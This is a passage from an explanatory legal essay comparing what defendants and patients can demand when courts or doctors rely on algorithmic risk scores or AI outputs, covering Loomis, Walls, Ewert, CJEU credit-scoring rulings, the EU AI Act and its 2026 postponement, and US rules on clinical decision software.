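- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS classifies a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.
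- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

The court expected the wording to change as new research appeared. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the judgment binds only Wisconsin courts.

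### Whether warnings can work when the method is secret

A judge can learn from these warnings that a score may be wrong, but not by how much. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain score reoffended in the national sample. The true figure in Wisconsin might be 45% or 70%, and a judge who reads that nobody has checked learns only to be less sure of the 60%. The warning about minority offenders at least suggests the direction of the error, but she would have to guess its size. A statistician with the formula and records of what happened to past defendants could estimate it for her.

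A general warning also failed in Skitka's experiment with the word "Verify" on the screen.

The trial judge in *Loomis* had not seen the five cautions when he passed sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence anyway, mainly because he said he would have imposed it without the score. But he said this after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and he had originally named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. He may have been sincere but mistaken, since people often follow advice they claim to discount. A provisional sentence written down before he opened the COMPAS report would have been far better evidence.

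The requirement for independent reasons has a similar weakness. The judge could point to the seriousness of the crime and to Loomis's record, and he described COMPAS as confirming his assessment. But COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites a long record and then a high score as confirmation may be counting the same convictions twice. Without the formula, the judge cannot tell how much new information the score adds.

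Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it, which she defined as depending on it. In practice the difference is one of degree. A judge who intended to impose five years and imposes six after seeing the score has relied on it for the extra year, even if she also weighed everything else. If the score never changes sentences, there is little reason to give it to judges.

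Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the Supreme Court itself had not understood COMPAS. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to submit a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason.

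The warnings still have some use because a defence lawyer who knows nothing about statistics can quote them, and a higher court can check whether the judge addressed them. They work best as prompts for argument, and would work better if someone in the courtroom could inspect the method.

### Access to the answers in Kansas

In *State v Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals gave a defendant more than Loomis got, although much less was at stake. John Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the normal sentence was probation. Staff assessed him with the LSI-R, a questionnaire that measures an offender's risk and needs, and rated him high risk. The judge therefore assigned him to community corrections instead of ordinary court services.

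Walls objected that he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer asked for the completed questionnaire but received only the cover page, which gave scores under general headings. The trial judge refused to release the rest. Kansas law entitled the defence to "diagnostic reports", but the judge reasoned that only a medical professional could make a diagnosis.

The appeal court vacated the sentence and ordered a new hearing at which Walls could see the questions, his answers and the number assigned to each. It held that the questionnaire was part of the pre-sentence report, which the defence has a right to see. Withholding it also violated due process, because Walls could not challenge the accuracy of the information that determined his conditions of probation.

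The case differs from *Loomis* partly because the court had to rely more on the score. Under Kansas law, a judge could not send an offender to community corrections unless he scored at moderate risk or higher on the LSI-R. The judge therefore could not claim that the result would have been the same without the score.

The ruling does not settle whether a defendant can see a secret scoring method, because Walls had not asked for proprietary material and the court excluded it from the order. The opinion is also unpublished, which gives it less force as precedent. But the numbers for each answer can help Walls challenge his score. If he was given a point for a drug problem he has never had, he can find the mistake and show how much it added.

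### The duty to check accuracy in Canada

In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that Canada's prison service used to make decisions about inmates. Developers had created the tools mostly from data on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown them to be accurate for Indigenous inmates.

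A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is accurate. By seven votes to two, the court declared that the service had broken this duty because it knew of concerns about the tools and kept using them without checking them. The dissenting judges thought that "information" meant facts about an inmate, such as whether he had been in a fight, and did not cover test results.

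The prison service failed because it had not done enough to find out whether the tools were wrong about Ewert. He did not have to prove that they were. Wisconsin had no local validation study of COMPAS either, but in *Loomis* its court responded by requiring a warning. The Canadian approach gives institutions a reason to do the research. It also suits complex models, because researchers can test a model's accuracy on a particular group without knowing how it works.

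Ewert received only a declaration that the service had broken the law. He would have to bring separate proceedings to challenge any decision about his own security level or release. The court rejected his constitutional arguments, so the ruling depends on the wording of one statute. Because that statute governs prisons, a defendant who objects to a score at sentencing would need another legal basis.

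### How reliance triggers rights in the EU

Northpointe knew how the score worked, but the judge who sentenced Loomis did not. For credit scores, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has closed a similar gap between the company that calculates the score and the one that uses it to make a decision.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

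SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to banks. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. On a narrow reading of Article 22, SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision, because it did not decide about the loan. The bank could not have explained the score, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

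The CJEU (2023) held in her case that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. A company that produces a score can therefore owe an explanation even when someone else makes the final decision.

The same reasoning might apply to a hospital that buys test results or risk estimates from an outside company, if its doctors nearly always act on them. Patients would then gain more rights the less their doctors used their own judgement. Article 22 also sets stricter conditions for automated decisions based on health data.

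But strong reliance may be difficult to prove. The judgment sets no percentage, and a high rate of agreement alone does not show that doctors depend on a system. A hospital that has not recorded its doctors' initial assessments may find it equally hard to prove that they do more than approve the output.

### What a meaningful explanation contains

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes the explanation that people can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. When she asked the firm behind the assessment to explain it, the firm sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good and said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

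An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to list the scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU recognised a right to an explanation but gave it a different form. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The company must give this explanation even if its system is complicated.

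The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation is short, and CK could use it to decide whether to dispute a fact, but she would not learn from it whether the company had a good reason to use that fact.

The words "actually applied" also seem to require a faithful explanation. A company that used a simple formula could easily provide one, but a company that used a deep network might have to rely on a post hoc method such as LIME, which can give a concise but wrong explanation. The judgment therefore gives companies a reason to choose an interpretable model when they cannot otherwise produce an explanation that is both intelligible and faithful, though the court did not require companies to do so.

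The company had also refused to disclose more because its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that such a company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with this rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

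This is a better compromise than Wisconsin's in *Loomis*, where neither the defendant nor any of the judges could inspect the method. CK may never see the full formula, but a judge or regulator can check whether the explanation she received is true.

### Which EU rules apply in criminal courts

A defendant awaiting sentence does not have CK's rights, because the GDPR does not cover the processing of personal data by authorities that investigate, prosecute or punish crime. A separate 2016 law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers that processing, including by criminal courts. Each member state must put the directive into national law.

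Article 11 of the directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously harm a person's interests, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. But the list of what a person can ask to see does not include "meaningful information about the logic involved". The directive's preamble mentions an explanation, but a preamble does not create a right by itself.

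A judge who reads a risk score and then passes sentence has not made a solely automated decision in the ordinary sense. A defence lawyer could argue, by analogy with SCHUFA, that the score itself counts as an automated decision if judges draw strongly on it. The argument might fail because SCHUFA concerned the GDPR, although the two laws use similar wording.

A defendant's better arguments probably come from the right to a fair trial, which generally includes a chance to see and answer the evidence against him. EU rules on criminal procedure also give him access to important case materials. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case about screening air passengers, the CJEU warned that opaque artificial intelligence could deprive people of an effective remedy, because it might be impossible to tell why a program had flagged them. National law and the judge will still largely determine how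 much of a risk score's method a defendant can see.

### Human oversight and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

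Awareness is a low standard, since learning about automation bias only partly protected Skitka's students from it. A developer could add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual and claim to have complied. A stricter regulator could require a test in which doctors or judges use the system with some errors planted in it, and have the developer report how many of the errors they caught. The wording of Article 14 would allow this, since it requires oversight to be *effective*.

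Article 86 lets a person demand a clear and meaningful explanation from an organisation that used the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision about her. The decision must significantly affect her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so it can apply when a judge or official makes the final choice.

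Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III. The list includes some tools that help courts interpret facts and apply the law, and some that authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. A court's risk score would probably fall into one of these groups if it counts as AI. The Act excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, and many court instruments are short points tables. But developers often use statistics to choose the weights in these tables, so lawyers can argue either way.

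Most diagnostic software is high-risk under Annex I instead, because it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, so it does not extend to a woman whose mammogram a classifier has misread. Annex III does include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, help decide who is eligible for public healthcare, or set prices for health insurance. A patient could therefore demand an explanation of why a program put her at the back of the emergency queue.

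### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Lawmakers have postponed much of the AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), an overview by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for medical devices and other products in Annex I start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

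Article 14 takes effect on the same schedule as these duties, so its oversight requirements will apply to a court's risk score from December 2027 and to a mammogram classifier from August 2028.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus postponed the main sections of Chapter III, which contains Article 14 and the rules that define a high-risk system. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, on enforcement, so on a literal reading it kept its original starting date of 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and an organisation can argue that no system has this status until the rules that define it apply. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a person who demands an explanation before December 2027 will probably face a dispute.

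The delay also affects whether people learn that a system was used in their case. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. This duty is in the postponed chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists it among the rights that the amendment affects. Even if Article 86 already applies, many people who could use it may not find out that they have a reason to.

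### The American test for medical software

American law makes the regulation of some medical software depend on whether a doctor can check its advice. Under a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment or patterns from other measuring devices.
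2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

A mammogram classifier fails the first condition even if it comes with a good explanation of its results. A program that reads a patient's written history and suggests myasthenia gravis might be exempt if it shows the doctor the antibody result and the guideline it used.

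In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued new guidance on this exemption, replacing its 2022 guidance. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how its method works and how well it performed in tests. The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer several options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance does not bind developers or courts, but companies can use it to judge what the FDA is likely to act on.

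The fourth condition draws a sensible distinction, because people reject more wrong advice when they can easily check it. But it concerns what the developer intends, so a program can remain exempt even if busy doctors accept nearly everything it recommends. In the SCHUFA judgment, by contrast, the credit agency's duties depended on how banks actually used its scores.

Language models make the condition harder to apply because their rationales can leave out what influenced the answer. A doctor who reads such a rationale can compare the recommendation with the patient's file, but she has not necessarily reviewed the basis for the recommendation. Developers who want the exemption would be more likely to qualify if their software cited specific findings and published sources that the doctor can verify.

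Since January 2025, federal rules have also required companies that sell federally certified electronic record systems to let users see certain details of the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, its training data, and how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these "model card" requirements to reduce the burden on developers. The requirements stay in force unless the department issues a final rule removing them, but the proposal gives companies little reason to improve their disclosures.

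None of these rules entitles a patient to an explanation. The disclosures are for doctors and hospitals, and only the government can enforce the FDA's device rules. A few states go slightly further. Texas, for example, requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, but not to explain its results.

### What a defendant and a patient can demand

Patients' most dependable right is access to their own records. US federal privacy rules let patients obtain the records a hospital uses to make decisions about them, which should include an AI system's result if the hospital keeps it in those records. The Court of Justice of the EU held in 2023 that patients can get a first copy of their medical records for free and without giving a reason. In 1992, Canada's Supreme Court recognised a patient's right of access to the information a doctor considered when advising or treating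 them. Patients can use these rights to find factual errors or take a scan to another doctor, but not to learn how a classifier works.

| Person | What they can demand | From whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant, Wisconsin | The COMPAS scores and listed answers, the written cautions, and independent reasons for the sentence | Sentencing court | Appeal for a new sentence, which may fail if the judge would have imposed the same one anyway |
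| Defendant, Kansas | The LSI-R questions, answers and the score for each, but not proprietary material | Sentencing court | New sentencing hearing |
| Federal prisoner, Canada | Reasonable steps to ensure that assessment tools are accurate for people like him | Prison service | Declaration that the service broke the law; separate review of individual decisions |
| Defendant, EU | Case materials under national law, and human intervention in solely automated decisions; an explanation under Article 86 if the tool is covered, with the starting date in dispute | Court or other authority that used the score | Appeal or complaint under national law |
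| Patient, EU | A copy of her data; an explanation of a solely automated decision, or of a score on which others draw strongly; an explanation under Article 86 for triage and eligibility systems, but not for most diagnostic software | Hospital, or the company that produced the score | Complaint to the data-protection authority, court action, or compensation for a breach of the GDPR |
| Patient, United States | A copy of her records and the information she needs to consent to treatment | Hospital or doctor | Complaint to the federal health department about access; a malpractice claim if negligence harmed her |
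| Patient, Canada | The medical records that her doctor considered | Doctor or hospital | Court order for access |
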